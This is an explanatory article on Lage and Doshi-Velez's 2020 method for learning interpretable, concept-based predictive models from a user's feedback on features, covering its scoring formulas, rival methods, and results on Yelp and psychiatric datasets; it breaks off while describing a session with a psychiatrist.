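# Isaac Lage and Finale Doshi-Velez on learning concept-based models with human feedback

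## What problem were Lage and Doshi-Velez trying to solve?

In 2020 Isaac Lage, a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, and Finale Doshi-Velez, Lage's supervisor, proposed a way to build predictive models from ideas the user already has. For example, a psychiatrist might answer questions about which entries in a medical record belong to the idea "anxiety". The method turns the answers into a rule and predicts from that rule and a few others like it. Lage and Doshi-Velez described it in a July workshop paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, and in a longer December preprint, *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*. Both papers belong to interpretable machine learning, the study of models whose workings people can follow and check.

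Their leading example is the hospital record, which contains very specific codes for prescriptions such as lorazepam (a sedative), diagnoses such as generalized anxiety, blood tests, and procedures. There are more than 10,000 possible diagnostic codes alone. Clinicians reason with broader concepts, such as "this patient has anxiety," so a model that assigns a weight to each code doesn't match how they think, even if they can read every weight.

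A *feature* is a raw input, here the number of times a code occurs in a patient's record. A *concept* is a higher-level property that a person uses to think about the domain, such as "anxiety". A *concept-based model* first computes concepts from features and then predicts from the concepts. In the notation of the December paper, the concept definition g turns the features x into the concepts c = g(x), and the prediction function f turns the concepts into the prediction ŷ = f(g(x)).

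Lage and Doshi-Velez wanted both stages to be *transparent*. Using Zachary Lipton's definition, they meant that a person can step through the computation in a reasonable time. Logistic regression on a few inputs is transparent because a person can multiply each input by its weight, add the results, and convert the sum to a probability. But transparency is of little use when the inputs mean nothing to the reader, so they also required the concepts to be *intuitive*, meaning that they match the user's own idea of them. This depends on the user, so inspecting the data can't show whether they do. Their problem was to find the most accurate f(g(x)) for which f and g are both transparent and g is also intuitive.

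### Concept bottleneck models

The closest existing design came from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They take an ordinary neural network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a penalty during training when a unit's output differs from the human label for its concept. The layer is called a bottleneck because everything the network uses for its prediction must pass through it. In one of their two applications, x is an x-ray of a knee, c is a set of ten gradings of features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and ŷ is the predicted severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. Each training case consists of the image x, the gradings c and the true severity y. New cases need no human gradings because the network estimates them.

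One can train g and f separately, train g first and then fit f to g's estimates, or train both at once. Joint training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much agreement with the human labels counts. Predicting through concepts did little harm to accuracy. On the x-rays, the joint model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts, the joint model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the standard network.

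The bottleneck allows *intervention*, in which a person corrects a concept's value for one case and the model predicts again. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that value. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the recorded gradings. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on the x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so this is what perfect corrections would achieve. Intervention also works only if the units stand for their concepts. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, so that training hardly rewarded agreement with the concept labels, substituting the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse.

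### Two objections

Lage and Doshi-Velez object that g in such a model is itself a black box. For the knees, g is an eighteen-layer image network. Users can see which concepts the model has assigned to a case but not why, so they cannot tell whether the model's "anxiety" concept matches their own. For example, Lage and Doshi-Velez note that adding an insomnia code to the anxiety concept might make it a better predictor of psychiatric outcomes, but the concept would no longer be what clinicians mean by anxiety. A clinician who then finds a large weight on "anxiety" in f will misinterpret it, even though the weight is correct.

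The natural check is concept accuracy, which is how often the learned concept agrees with the reference concept on held-out cases. Koh and colleagues rely on it, but they concede in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can still score well if the held-out cases are skewed in the same way. In one experiment, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one kind of place per species in training and shuffling the places for the test. The bottleneck models misidentified the species about 48 to 50% of the time, compared with 63% for the standard network, so the concepts did help. But the concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% on the original photographs. The network had presumably learned to use some of the background to predict plumage, though the cutting and pasting may have caused some of the extra errors.

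Later work has been more critical of concept bottleneck models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied interpretability tools to trained models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists information leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept, as a known fault of the original method.

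The other objection is that somebody has to do the work of supplying c for the training cases. Koh and colleagues could use existing labels from radiologists in a large osteoarthritis study and from crowdworkers who had described the birds. (The crowdworkers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or rufous, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species.) Labelling a concept in health records usually requires a chart review, in which someone reads a patient's file to judge whether the condition was present. Lage and Doshi-Velez point out that this is far slower than labelling an image. Their psychiatric dataset had 9,802 patients and 989 features, but no concept labels.

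Koh and colleagues call the need for labelled concepts a drawback, but argue that the labels can be worth the effort. On the x-rays, a bottleneck model with about a quarter of the data did as well as a standard network with all of it, and a doctor who has to look at an image anyway may be able to add a few gradings with little extra effort. This seems right for radiology, where the bone spur is visible in the image. It is much less convincing for old psychiatric records, which a doctor would have to reread to label. For tasks without an agreed set of concepts, Koh and colleagues suggested learning the concepts by questioning people interactively, which they left to future work.

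### Asking about features instead of cases

Lage and Doshi-Velez answer both objections by asking about features instead of patients, as in "does lorazepam belong to anxiety?" rather than "does this patient have anxiety?" The answers produce a list of features that defines the concept, and a patient counts as having anxiety if any feature on the list occurs in their record. The user can check the definition by reading the list, and nobody has to label patients.

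Medical researchers already define conditions in much this way. The workshop paper cites a published rule for type 2 diabetes that requires at least one diagnosis code for the disease and at least one prescription for a blood-sugar drug other than insulin. Experts write such rules by hand, slowly and over many revisions. They can easily think of the first code or two, but have more trouble listing the many less common features, which for anxiety include the drugs alprazolam, clonazepam and lorazepam. The method therefore has the user start each concept with one feature, then proposes others for the user to accept or reject.

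Under such simple rules, a patient who received lorazepam for some other reason still counts as anxious. In the December paper's version, any one feature from the list is enough, so the diabetes rule, which uses "and", would not fit.

Earlier researchers had also asked people about features. In 2004, Godbole, Harpale and colleagues presented HIClass, a program whose users label words as well as documents, in *Document Classification Through Interactive Supervision of Document and Term Labels*. Lage and Doshi-Velez rely on a measurement that Raghavan, Madani and Jones reported in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (2006). Eight people, six of them graduate students, worked on tasks such as telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, or picking out news reports on Hurricane Mitch. They marked words and short phrases, shown one at a time, as relevant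 or not, and then sorted whole documents. On average, they took 2.82 seconds to label a feature and 14.31 seconds to label a document, about five times as long.

The quick answers were also fairly good. Raghavan and colleagues used the labels of the whole collection to rank the features statistically, then compared people's choices with the top twenty. People found 65% of these, while a classifier that had seen 50 labelled documents found 38%. One participant without a background in finance kept confusing articles on company earnings with articles on acquisitions, but still recognised 14 of the 20 useful features. The missing context bothered people, and one did not realise that "ct" stood for cents until they saw the documents. On average, participants rated documents slightly easier to label than features.

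The fivefold time saving applies to each answer, but training a classifier takes many answers. In the system that Raghavan and colleagues simulated, each round asks the user about one document and up to ten features, which by their timings takes about three times as long as the document alone. Labelling seven documents and answering fifty feature questions would take about four minutes, while labelling 22 documents with no feature questions would take a little over five. Their results allow a comparison at only those two points, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a classifier finds the right documents without false alarms. On the Hurricane Mitch task, the version with feature questions scored much higher, 0.60 to 0.08. On the other four tasks, the version with 22 documents scored higher, by 0.03 to 0.11. The gain per minute therefore depends heavily on the task, and it was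 largest where a single name is nearly enough to identify the right documents. Charts take much longer to read than news reports, which should favour feature questions further, but the December paper gives no timings for clinicians.

The earlier work also had a different purpose. Raghavan and colleagues asked whether a word helps to tell two classes apart, and used the answers to train a better classifier from fewer labelled documents. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) made the same kind of exchange fast enough to run in real time, and also measured success by accuracy. An insomnia code could well help to separate the classes and so count as "relevant". Lage and Doshi-Velez ask the user whether the code belongs to the concept, and leave it out if the user says no, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

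### Lage's earlier work with people in the loop

Lage had already used people's responses to help choose a model. Researchers commonly optimise a computable proxy for interpretability, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) instead measured interpretability by testing people. They looked for the model M with the highest p(X|M)p(M), where p(X|M) is high if the model fits the data X accurately and the prior p(M) is high if people find the model easy to follow. To estimate p(M), they showed participants a decision tree and the feature values of one case, asked what the tree would predict, and timed the answer. They gave models with shorter average response times a higher prior.

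The researchers first trained 500 accurate trees for each dataset, too many to time people on every one. They had participants answer eight questions about one tree. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimated the response time for each untested tree from the times for similar trees, along with a margin of uncertainty. The researchers next tested the tree with the lowest estimate after subtracting the uncertainty, which favours trees that look quick to read and trees they knew little about. They repeated this for ten rounds. The participants were machine-learning researchers, nine working with a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms and seven with census data about income.

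Response times fell in both experiments, but with so few participants the differences were not statistically significant. The search chose the tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and the one with the fewest features on the census data, which suggests that no single proxy for interpretability would have worked for both. In an earlier pilot with paid online workers, response times varied so much that Lage and colleagues abandoned that approach as too expensive.

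People in that study could only choose among finished models and could not change the features. The next year, Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people invented tasks about recipes and medicines for aliens in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), which also appeared as *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They found that newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. Those concepts were new to every participant, whereas the 2020 method starts from concepts the user already has.

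### Two versions of the work

Lage presented the workshop paper at the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, part of the 2020 conference where Koh and colleagues published their bottleneck models. Lage and Doshi-Velez posted the December paper to the preprint server arXiv. Lage's *Curriculum vitae* from about 2022 still lists it under manuscripts in preparation, with "ArXiv" as the only venue.

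The longer December paper differs from the workshop paper in both method and experiments. In the workshop paper, a concept can require a minimum count of its features, a small neural network helps pick the proposals, and a practising psychiatrist tries the system live. For December, Lage and Doshi-Velez dropped the minimum count, replaced the network with a direct trial of each candidate feature, and reported tests with simulated users only. The accuracy figures also differ between the versions, even on the same two datasets.

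## How does the method learn a concept from a person's answers?

The December paper writes the problem as an optimisation over f and g, given a set of cases with known outcomes y:

maximise accuracy(f(g(x)), y)

subject to three constraints: f is interpretable, g is interpretable, and g is intuitive.

Lage and Doshi-Velez meet the first two constraints by allowing only simple forms for f and g. To meet the third, the program has to ask the user, but it can't ask about every pair of a feature and a concept. The 989 features of the psychiatric data and the four concepts of the December tests make 3,956 pairs. The simulated user in those tests answers at most ten questions per concept, or about 1% of the pairs, so the choice of questions matters a lot.

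### The form of the model

The concept definition g is a table A of zeros and ones, with a row for each feature and a column for each concept. If Aᵢⱼ = 1, feature i is on the list for concept j. Writing xᵢ for the number of times feature i occurs in a patient's record, the value of concept j is

cⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

A concept is present if any one of its listed features is present, and further occurrences make no difference. Learning a concept means deciding which entries in its column should be 1.

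The prediction function f is a logistic regression on the concepts:

ŷ = σ(Wᵀc + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

W holds one weight per concept, b is a constant called the bias, and σ turns the total into a probability. UCLA OARC's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* explains that logistic regression treats the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the inputs. Switching on a concept with weight w therefore multiplies the odds by eʷ.

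The workshop paper shows a small model of this kind, built with a psychiatrist. It predicts whether a patient with depression will receive an atypical antipsychotic (one of the newer antipsychotic drugs) within a year of their first antidepressant.

| Concept | Features on its list | Weight | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | "other insomnia" diagnosis, trazodone | 0.704 | 2.02 |
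| Anxiety | two anxiety diagnoses, lorazepam, clonazepam, alprazolam | 0.589 | 1.80 |
| Overweight | obesity, high blood fats, glucose test, two type 2 diabetes codes, glyburide | −0.231 | 0.79 |

Suppose a patient's record contains one prescription for trazodone, one for lorazepam, and nothing else from the lists. Insomnia and anxiety are 1 and overweight is 0, so the total is 0.704 + 0.589 = 1.293, plus the bias. The patient's odds of receiving the drug are 2.02 × 1.80, or about 3.6, times those of a patient with none of the three concepts. An obesity code would lower this to about 2.9 times. These numbers don't give a probability because the workshop paper doesn't report the bias, which sets the odds for a patient with none of the concepts.

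The figure prints each rule with "> 1", which would require at least two occurrences, but the text gives the same insomnia rule with "≥ 1". The text is almost certainly right, because the smoothed version of the rule in the appendix also switches on at the threshold itself.

A user who agrees with the three lists can interpret this model from its three weights and ignore the thirteen underlying features. The main claim behind the method is that inspecting f is enough to interpret the whole model if the concepts match the user's own.

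### The loop of questions

The user starts by naming one seed feature for each concept, such as the generalized anxiety code for anxiety. The program fits f to the concepts as the seeds define them, then proposes a feature for the first concept. If the user accepts it, the program changes the entry of A for that feature and concept to 1 and refits f. If the user rejects it, A and f stay the same. Either way, the program records the answer and doesn't ask about that pair again. After a fixed number of proposals it moves to the next concept, because constantly switching between concepts would tire the user.

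The program goes through the concepts only once and never removes a feature. It picks features for the first concept while the later ones still consist of their seeds alone. This step-by-step search is not guaranteed to find the most accurate model that the user would accept.

Each seed also counts as a rejected feature for every other concept. If the user chooses the code for generalized anxiety as a seed for the anxiety concept, the program will never propose that code for insomnia. Lage and Doshi-Velez assume that people choose seeds that belong clearly to one concept. They don't assume this for later proposals, so the user can accept a drug such as lorazepam for both anxiety and insomnia.

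The method always satisfies the intuitiveness constraint. Lage and Doshi-Velez count g as intuitive if the user has chosen or accepted every feature on every list. This is true at the start, when the lists contain only seeds, and it remains true after every answer because the method adds a feature only if the user accepts it.

This guarantee covers only what is on a list, so a list can satisfy the constraint and still be incomplete. For example, an anxiety list containing only the generalized anxiety code satisfies it but misses every patient whose doctor recorded the condition in another way.

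The method also assumes that the user's answers are right. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that a user might find a feature intuitive even though adding it moves the definition away from what they mean by the concept, and they leave open how often this would happen. Raghavan and colleagues distinguished an "oracle", whose answers are close to perfect, from a "teacher", a real person who may be wrong. Their system also shows the teacher whole documents, which can correct a mistake like the one about "ct". In the December paper, users answer questions only about features, so a psychiatrist who misjudges a code sees no patient records that might correct the mistake.

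### Scoring the candidates

A question is useful if it is about a feature that would improve the predictions and that the user is likely to accept. The program scores a feature separately on each of these two criteria.

To compute the *predictiveness score*, the method adds each untried feature to the concept in turn, measures the accuracy of the whole model, and removes the feature. It doesn't refit the weights in f during these trials because doing so for every candidate would take too long. On the restaurant reviews, the other dataset in the paper, each proposal took about two seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Lage and Doshi-Velez consider this fast enough for live use, citing a report by Lund and colleagues that participants couldn't complete a task when updates took more than ten seconds.

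Adding a feature to a concept's list affects only the patients who have that feature and nothing else already on the list. Suppose one of these patients has a total of −0.3, including the bias. The model predicts "no", because a total below zero means a probability below one half. If the feature is added to the list for anxiety, which has a weight of 0.589, the total rises to about 0.29 and the prediction becomes "yes". For a patient who started at −0.8, the total would rise only to about −0.21 and the prediction would remain "no". Accuracy improves if more patients switch to the right answer than to the wrong one.

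This makes the score rather coarse, because when a concept's weight is too small to move anyone's prediction across zero, every candidate gives the same accuracy. Lage and Doshi-Velez evidently ran into this problem, since they chose seeds for their experiments that gave each concept a large enough weight for new features to matter, and dropped several that often failed to. They say that a real user would likewise check the concepts and seeds before starting.

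The *intuitiveness score* uses the user's answers so far to estimate whether they will accept a feature. It is based on a Gaussian random field, a model that Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty introduced in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (2003) for problems where labels are hard to obtain. They connect data points in a graph, with strong connections between similar points, and treat a labelling as improbable if strongly connected points have different labels. In the December paper, the points are features, and each concept has its own set of labels, with 1 for accepted features and 0 for rejected ones.

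The method measures how similar two features are using Jaccard similarity (J). In its simplest form, J is the number of patients who have both features divided by the number who have at least one. If 300 patients have lorazepam, 200 have clonazepam and 100 of these have both, J is 100/400, or 0.25. The method uses this measure because synonymous codes tend to appear interchangeably across a patient's history.

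That seems plausible for two diagnosis codes that doctors use loosely. It seems less plausible for two drugs that doctors prescribe as alternatives, since few patients would have both even though both belong to the concept. Conversely, two distinct conditions that often occur together will look similar. Zhu and colleagues warned more generally that the graph is often a poor estimate and may not reflect the distinction one cares about.

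### From similarity to a probability

The formula for the intuitiveness score in the December paper appears to contain a misprint. It gives the score of feature i for concept j as

exp(½ Σ J(i, i′)(labelᵢ − labelᵢ′)²),

where the sum runs over the features i′ that already have an answer for that concept. Here a disagreement with a similar feature raises the score, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The workshop paper has a minus sign inside the exponential and divides by a normalising constant, as Zhu and colleagues do.

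With both restored, the formula reduces to something simple. Let s₊ be the candidate's total similarity to the features accepted for the concept, and s₋ its total similarity to the rejected ones. If the user were to accept the candidate, its label would be 1. The squared difference would then be 0 for each accepted feature and 1 for each rejected one, so the sum would be s₋ and the answer would get a weight of e^(−s₋/2). If the user were to reject it, the weight would be e^(−s₊/2) by the same argument. Dividing the first weight by the total of the two gives

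P(accept) = e^(−s₋/2) / (e^(−s₋/2) + e^(−s₊/2)) = σ((s₊ − s₋)/2).

The probability of acceptance is thus the logistic function of half the difference between the two totals. For s₊ = 0.6 and s₋ = 0.2, it is σ(0.2), or about 0.55. A candidate that resembles nothing the user has judged has a probability of exactly 0.5.

Without the normalising constant, the score for acceptance would be e^(−s₋/2) alone, and similarity to accepted features would have no effect. The probabilities will usually be close to one half, because the similarities are fractions and the user has answered only a few questions. This does no harm, since the program uses the score only to rank candidates, and the ranking depends on s₊ − s₋.

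The formula is also simpler than the method of Zhu and colleagues, in which a label can reach a point through a chain of unlabelled neighbours. The sum in the December paper covers only features the user has already judged. An accepted lorazepam code therefore does not count in favour of a drug that resembles clonazepam unless that drug also resembles lorazepam directly.

### Combining the two scores

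The program takes the k untried features with the highest predictiveness scores and proposes the one with the highest intuitiveness score. Raising k shifts the choice from depending only on predictiveness, at k = 1, to depending only on intuitiveness, when k equals the number of features. Because the program uses the scores only to rank features, nobody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given chance of acceptance.

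Lage and Doshi-Velez set k to 5% of the features, about 49 in the psychiatric data and 61 in the reviews. They had no spare set of concepts to tune k on and chose a value in advance that they considered neither too strict nor too loose.

Lage and Doshi-Velez demonstrate the need for both scores on an artificial dataset of 10,000 cases. Each concept has four features, in two pairs. For each pair, the program draws a hidden value that is 1 in a quarter of cases, and each of the two features copies it with a 5% chance of error. Features in a pair are therefore near-duplicates, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.71, while features from different pairs have a similarity of about 0.16 by chance. They compare a concept with two such pairs to diabetes, where type 1 and type 2 patients form separate groups. Two of the concepts also have a similar effect on the outcome, as anxiety and insomnia might.

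Suppose the user seeds one of these two concepts with a feature coloured yellow in the paper's diagram. That concept should also include the other yellow feature and two green ones. Two cyan features belong to the other concept.

With the intuitiveness score alone, the program first proposes the second yellow feature, which resembles the seed. The next proposal is a guess, because the green features are no more similar to the yellow ones than the cyan features are.

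With the predictiveness score alone, the program first proposes a green feature. This extends the concept to another 20% of all cases, whereas the second yellow feature would add only about 5%, because the seed already covers most of the cases that have it. Once the first green feature is on the list, the second green feature is nearly redundant for the same reason. The cyan features now score higher, since they predict the same outcome. The program proposes one and the user rejects it, but the answer doesn't affect the score, so the program proposes the other as well. Its fourth and last proposal is the second green feature, so it never asks about the second yellow one.

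The combined method recovers after the first rejection. At that point, the second green feature has a total similarity of 0.87 to the accepted features and 0.16 to the rejected cyan one. For the second cyan feature, these values are 0.32 and 0.71. The seeds of other concepts lower both features' scores equally, so the green feature and the remaining yellow one rank well ahead of the cyan one.

Lage and Doshi-Velez repeated the test on 20 random versions of the data, with four proposals per concept.

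| Ranking of proposals | Concept accuracy | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Predictiveness only | 0.978 | 0.966 |
| Intuitiveness only | 0.892 | 0.858 |

Lage and Doshi-Velez designed this dataset to make each score fail on its own, so it is better for illustrating why the scores are combined than for measuring how much the combination helps. Even on this dataset, using predictiveness alone lowered concept accuracy by less than two percentage points. One reason is that the user still had to approve every feature, so a bad proposal wasted a question but did not damage the concept.

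### What changed between the two versions

In the workshop paper, the program set each concept's minimum count, or threshold, by trial. After each accepted feature, it tried every value from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the highest downstream accuracy.

The user never approved the threshold, so "anxiety" could have come to mean "at least six entries from this list" just because that predicted prescriptions better. In the December paper, a definition consists only of its list, so the user's answers cover all of it. However, the rule can no longer require repeated evidence.

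The predictiveness score also changed. The workshop paper's neural network contained a copy of the current concept for each untried feature, with that feature added. The network made its prediction from a weighted average of the copies, with positive weights that summed to one. To make this trainable, Lage and Doshi-Velez replaced the hard switch in the concept rule with a steep but smooth curve. They then adjusted the weights in 200 small steps of gradient descent to reduce the prediction error, and used the final weights as the scores, since copies that helped the prediction ended up with large weights.

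They adopted this design for speed, but it evaluates a mixture of candidates even though the model will contain only one. The December version tests the actual change. Dropping the thresholds probably made this easier, since trying 20 thresholds for each of 989 features would have required nearly 20,000 evaluations per proposal.

Both versions include a "no change" option for when no candidate would help. In the workshop paper, the program can propose a feature only if it scores higher than this option on predictiveness, although Lage and Doshi-Velez note that the scores are approximate and the program could still propose a harmful feature. The December paper adds a dummy feature that leaves the concept as it is, and the program skips the question whenever the dummy ranks first. But the final choice among the top k depends on intuitiveness, and Lage and Doshi-Velez don't explain how the dummy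 ranks on that score. If fewer than k features improve accuracy, a program following the rule as written could propose a feature that reduces accuracy.

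## How well did it work, and how was it tested?

Neither dataset came with concept labels, so the results couldn't be checked against what a user meant by a concept such as "anxiety". Lage and Doshi-Velez therefore wrote a list of features for each concept and used a simulated user, a program that accepts a proposed feature if it is on the list and rejects it otherwise. This let them repeat the same test many times and compare their method with others. Only one real person, a psychiatrist, tried the system.

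### The tasks and the written concepts

One dataset covers 7,496 restaurants on Yelp. The features are counts of 1,228 words, each found in the reviews of 10% to 25% of the restaurants. The model predicts whether a restaurant's average rating is good (at least four stars) or bad (at most two).

The other dataset covers 9,802 patients with depression from two New England hospitals. The model uses counts of 989 codes from the two years before a patient's first antidepressant to predict whether the patient will receive an atypical antipsychotic in the year after. Both datasets are split evenly between the two outcomes, so guessing gives a downstream accuracy of 0.5.

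The concepts in the December paper vary a lot in size:

| Task | Concept | Features on its list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Mention of service | 23 | waiter, manager, reservation |
| Restaurants | Positive ambiance | 16 | cozy, vibe, music |
| Restaurants | Positive food texture | 9 | crispy, juicy, moist |
| Patients | Anxiety | 11 | anxiety diagnoses, lorazepam |
| Patients | Addiction | 13 | alcohol and tobacco diagnoses |
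| Patients | Hospital or emergency visit | 19 | codes for inpatient care |
| Patients | Female gender | 70 | pregnancy and gynaecology codes |

In each run, every concept started with one seed feature, and the program made ten proposals for it. Lage and Doshi-Velez did 25 runs, each with randomly chosen seeds, and measured accuracy on the 20% of cases they had held out.

### The rival methods

Two of the rival methods also learn concepts from a user's answers. In the active-learning method, the user labels cases instead of features, and the program fits a sparse logistic regression for each concept, which gives most features a weight of zero. It starts by treating every case with the seed feature as an example of the concept, and adds one random case without the concept. It then considers 100 random cases, uses their true labels to work out which one's label would most improve the final predictions,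 and asks the user about that case. A real system would have to estimate those labels, so this method had some advantage in the test.

The idea comes from Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009), in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*. Their program, CueFlik, shows people an overview of what it has learned and lets them choose examples to teach an image search engine a concept such as "product photo". Amershi and colleagues object to systems that pick the examples themselves and treat the user "simply as an information oracle", which is roughly what the rival method in the December tests does.

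The other interactive method used for comparison is a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. In *Labeled Anchors and a Scalable, Transparent, and Interactive Classifier*, Lund, Cowley and colleagues (2018) let users adjust the topics with anchor words, which have a non-zero probability in only one topic. Five students had forty minutes to edit the anchors freely while watching the accuracy change, and they raised accuracy on held-out product reviews by 2.31% on average. To make the interaction comparable with their own, Lage and Doshi-Velez reduced it to accepting or rejecting one proposed anchor at a time. Both comparison methods therefore allowed more limited interaction than their designers intended.

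The rival methods pass a probability for each concept to the prediction function, while the new method passes only 0 or 1. This gave them one advantage, because a probability can carry more information about the case and so help the final prediction.

The remaining three baselines do not use concepts. They are a sparse logistic regression with about as many features as there are concepts, a small neural network with one hidden unit per concept, and a random forest of 200 decision trees.

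### The December results

| Method | Restaurants, downstream | Restaurants, concept | Patients, downstream | Patients, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and Doshi-Velez | 0.780 | 0.707 | 0.606 | 0.778 |
| Active learning | 0.753 | 0.612 | 0.581 | 0.598 |
| Topic model | 0.811 | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.648 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 0.696 | – | 0.588 | – |
| Neural network | 0.909 | – | 0.635 | – |
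| Random forest | 0.935 | – | 0.670 | – |

The method had the highest concept accuracy on both tasks, leading by 0.095 on one and 0.130 on the other. The standard errors are 0.013 or less, so the random choice of seeds does not explain the lead. On downstream accuracy, the method beat active learning but not the topic model, which was clearly better on restaurants and slightly better on patients. Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest that topic models may be well suited to text.

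Using concepts made predictions much less accurate. On each task, the method improved on the 0.5 expected from guessing by a little under two thirds as much as the random forest did. Predicting antipsychotics was also hard for every method. Even the random forest was wrong about a third of the patients.

The method's win over sparse logistic regression means less than it seems to, because that model could use only three or four features, while each concept can draw on as many as eleven. The workshop paper also tested a larger sparse regression, with 27 words or 61 codes, roughly one for each question the user could answer. It was more accurate than the method's version at the time, scoring 0.764 against 0.756 on restaurants and 0.641 against 0.604 on patients. The December paper omits this comparison. Lage and Doshi-Velez have a reasonable reply, though it concerns interpretability rather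 than accuracy. Nobody chose the regression's features for their meaning, and weights on overlapping codes are easy to misread.

The December paper lists the words each method learned for restaurants in the run with its highest concept accuracy. The competing active-learning method's food texture concept included "creamy" but also "macdonalds", "shift" and "perhaps". The topic model's included "vegas". Because the new method has the user check every word, its concepts contained only sensible ones, such as "welcoming" and "vibe" for ambiance and "juicy" and "moist" for food texture.

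Its service concept consists of a single word, "reservation", which must be its seed, so ten chances to ask about service added no words in that run. If a restaurant's reviewers complained about the waiters, its reviews would count as not mentioning service unless one of them also included "reservation".

A learned list contains only features from the reference list, so if the reference concept is present whenever any listed feature is, the method can miss cases but never produce a false alarm. A concept accuracy of 0.707 then means that, averaged over the three concepts, the learned lists missed the concept in 29% of all restaurants. For patients the figure is 22%. The questions did help. On the patient data, they more than doubled the number of cases marked as having a concept, compared with the seeds alone.

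### Accepting every proposal

The workshop paper includes an experiment called "Add All", in which the program accepts every proposal without asking anyone. The table shows it alongside variants that rank proposals by only one of the method's two scores.

| Variant in the workshop paper | Restaurants, downstream | Restaurants, concept | Patients, downstream | Patients, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
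| Both scores | 0.756 | 0.806 | 0.604 | 0.811 |
| Predictiveness only | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.606 | 0.807 |
| Intuitiveness only | 0.747 | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.812 |
| Add All | 0.854 | 0.759 | 0.648 | 0.634 |

Accepting every proposal, as Add All does, made the predictions much better but the concepts worse. Lage and Doshi-Velez take this as evidence that the user's feedback is crucial for keeping the concepts aligned. The result also suggests that most of the lost accuracy comes from the user's refusals rather than from the simple form of the model. Add All uses the same simple rules and the same logistic regression, yet it closed more than half of the gap to the random forest on restaurants and two thirds of it on patients. Judging by the length of the final lists, the simulated user accepted about 5 of 30 possible proposals on restaurants and 20 of 70 on patients.

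In the restaurant results, most of the words on the lists are wrong with Add All, but concept accuracy fell by less than five points. At 0.759, it was still above the best rival in the workshop paper, which scored 0.739. Either the rivals were very weak or concept accuracy is not very sensitive to wrong words.

The workshop paper's results can't be compared with the December paper's because the experiments differed. The workshop paper used seven patient concepts, including insomnia, older age and overweight, which the December paper did not use. Its algorithm also chose a minimum count for each concept, and its active-learning baseline had different settings. Both papers used the same restaurant concepts, and there the method's concept accuracy fell from 0.806 in the workshop paper to 0.707 in the December paper. The best baseline's accuracy also fell, from 0.739 to 0.612, so the drop is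 not good evidence that the December algorithm is worse.

### Did both scores matter?

In the workshop paper, combining the scores made almost no difference on real data. Each single-score variant came within 0.01 of the combined one in downstream accuracy, and ranking by intuitiveness alone gave slightly higher concept accuracy than the combined score.

The December paper has stronger results for the combination. Lage and Doshi-Velez tried both orders of the two rankings with four values of k, the number of candidates that pass the first ranking. These values ranged from 1% to 25% of the features. Seven of the eight variants had higher downstream accuracy than either score alone, and the eighth, with k at 25%, did about as well. The version they had chosen in advance, with k at 5%, had the highest concept accuracy on restaurants and was among the best on patients.

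They also counted accepted proposals, reasoning that a user will lose interest in a system that rarely suggests anything relevant. Ranking proposals by intuitiveness alone led to the most acceptances, ranking by predictiveness alone led to the fewest, and the combined versions fell in between.

### Picking features by hand

Instead of answering questions, a user could write the lists directly. To simulate this, Lage and Doshi-Velez drew features at random from the reference lists and measured downstream accuracy as the lists grew. On patients, some concepts needed up to about 50 features to match what the method achieved with ten proposals each. Only the list for female gender is that long, so the other three lists were complete by then. In the workshop paper, four codes per concept were enough for patients and five words for restaurants, so the method's advantage was much smaller. A clinician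 would also probably think of common and important codes first, and so do better than a random draw.

In the December tests on restaurants, even the complete lists never performed as well as the method. Lage and Doshi-Velez conclude that some words belong to a concept but hurt the predictions, and that their method helps by avoiding them. This could happen with the service list, where "manager" presumably turns up in complaints and "reservation" in reviews of better restaurants, but the rule counts both words as the same evidence.

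This result complicates the method's main claim, though. The complete list has a concept accuracy of 1 by definition. If it predicts worse than a partial list, the method gets some of its downstream accuracy by leaving the concept incomplete. A user who reads a weight on "mention of service" would need to remember that the weight really applies to "reservation".

### The session with a psychiatrist

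For the workshop paper, Lage interviewed a practising psychiatrist with experience evaluating machine-learning models over Zoom. After a short practice round, the psychiatrist reviewed ten proposed features for each of three concepts agreed beforehand: insomnia, anxiety and overweight. Using a command-line tool, the psychiatrist could accept a feature, reject it or assign it to another of the concepts.

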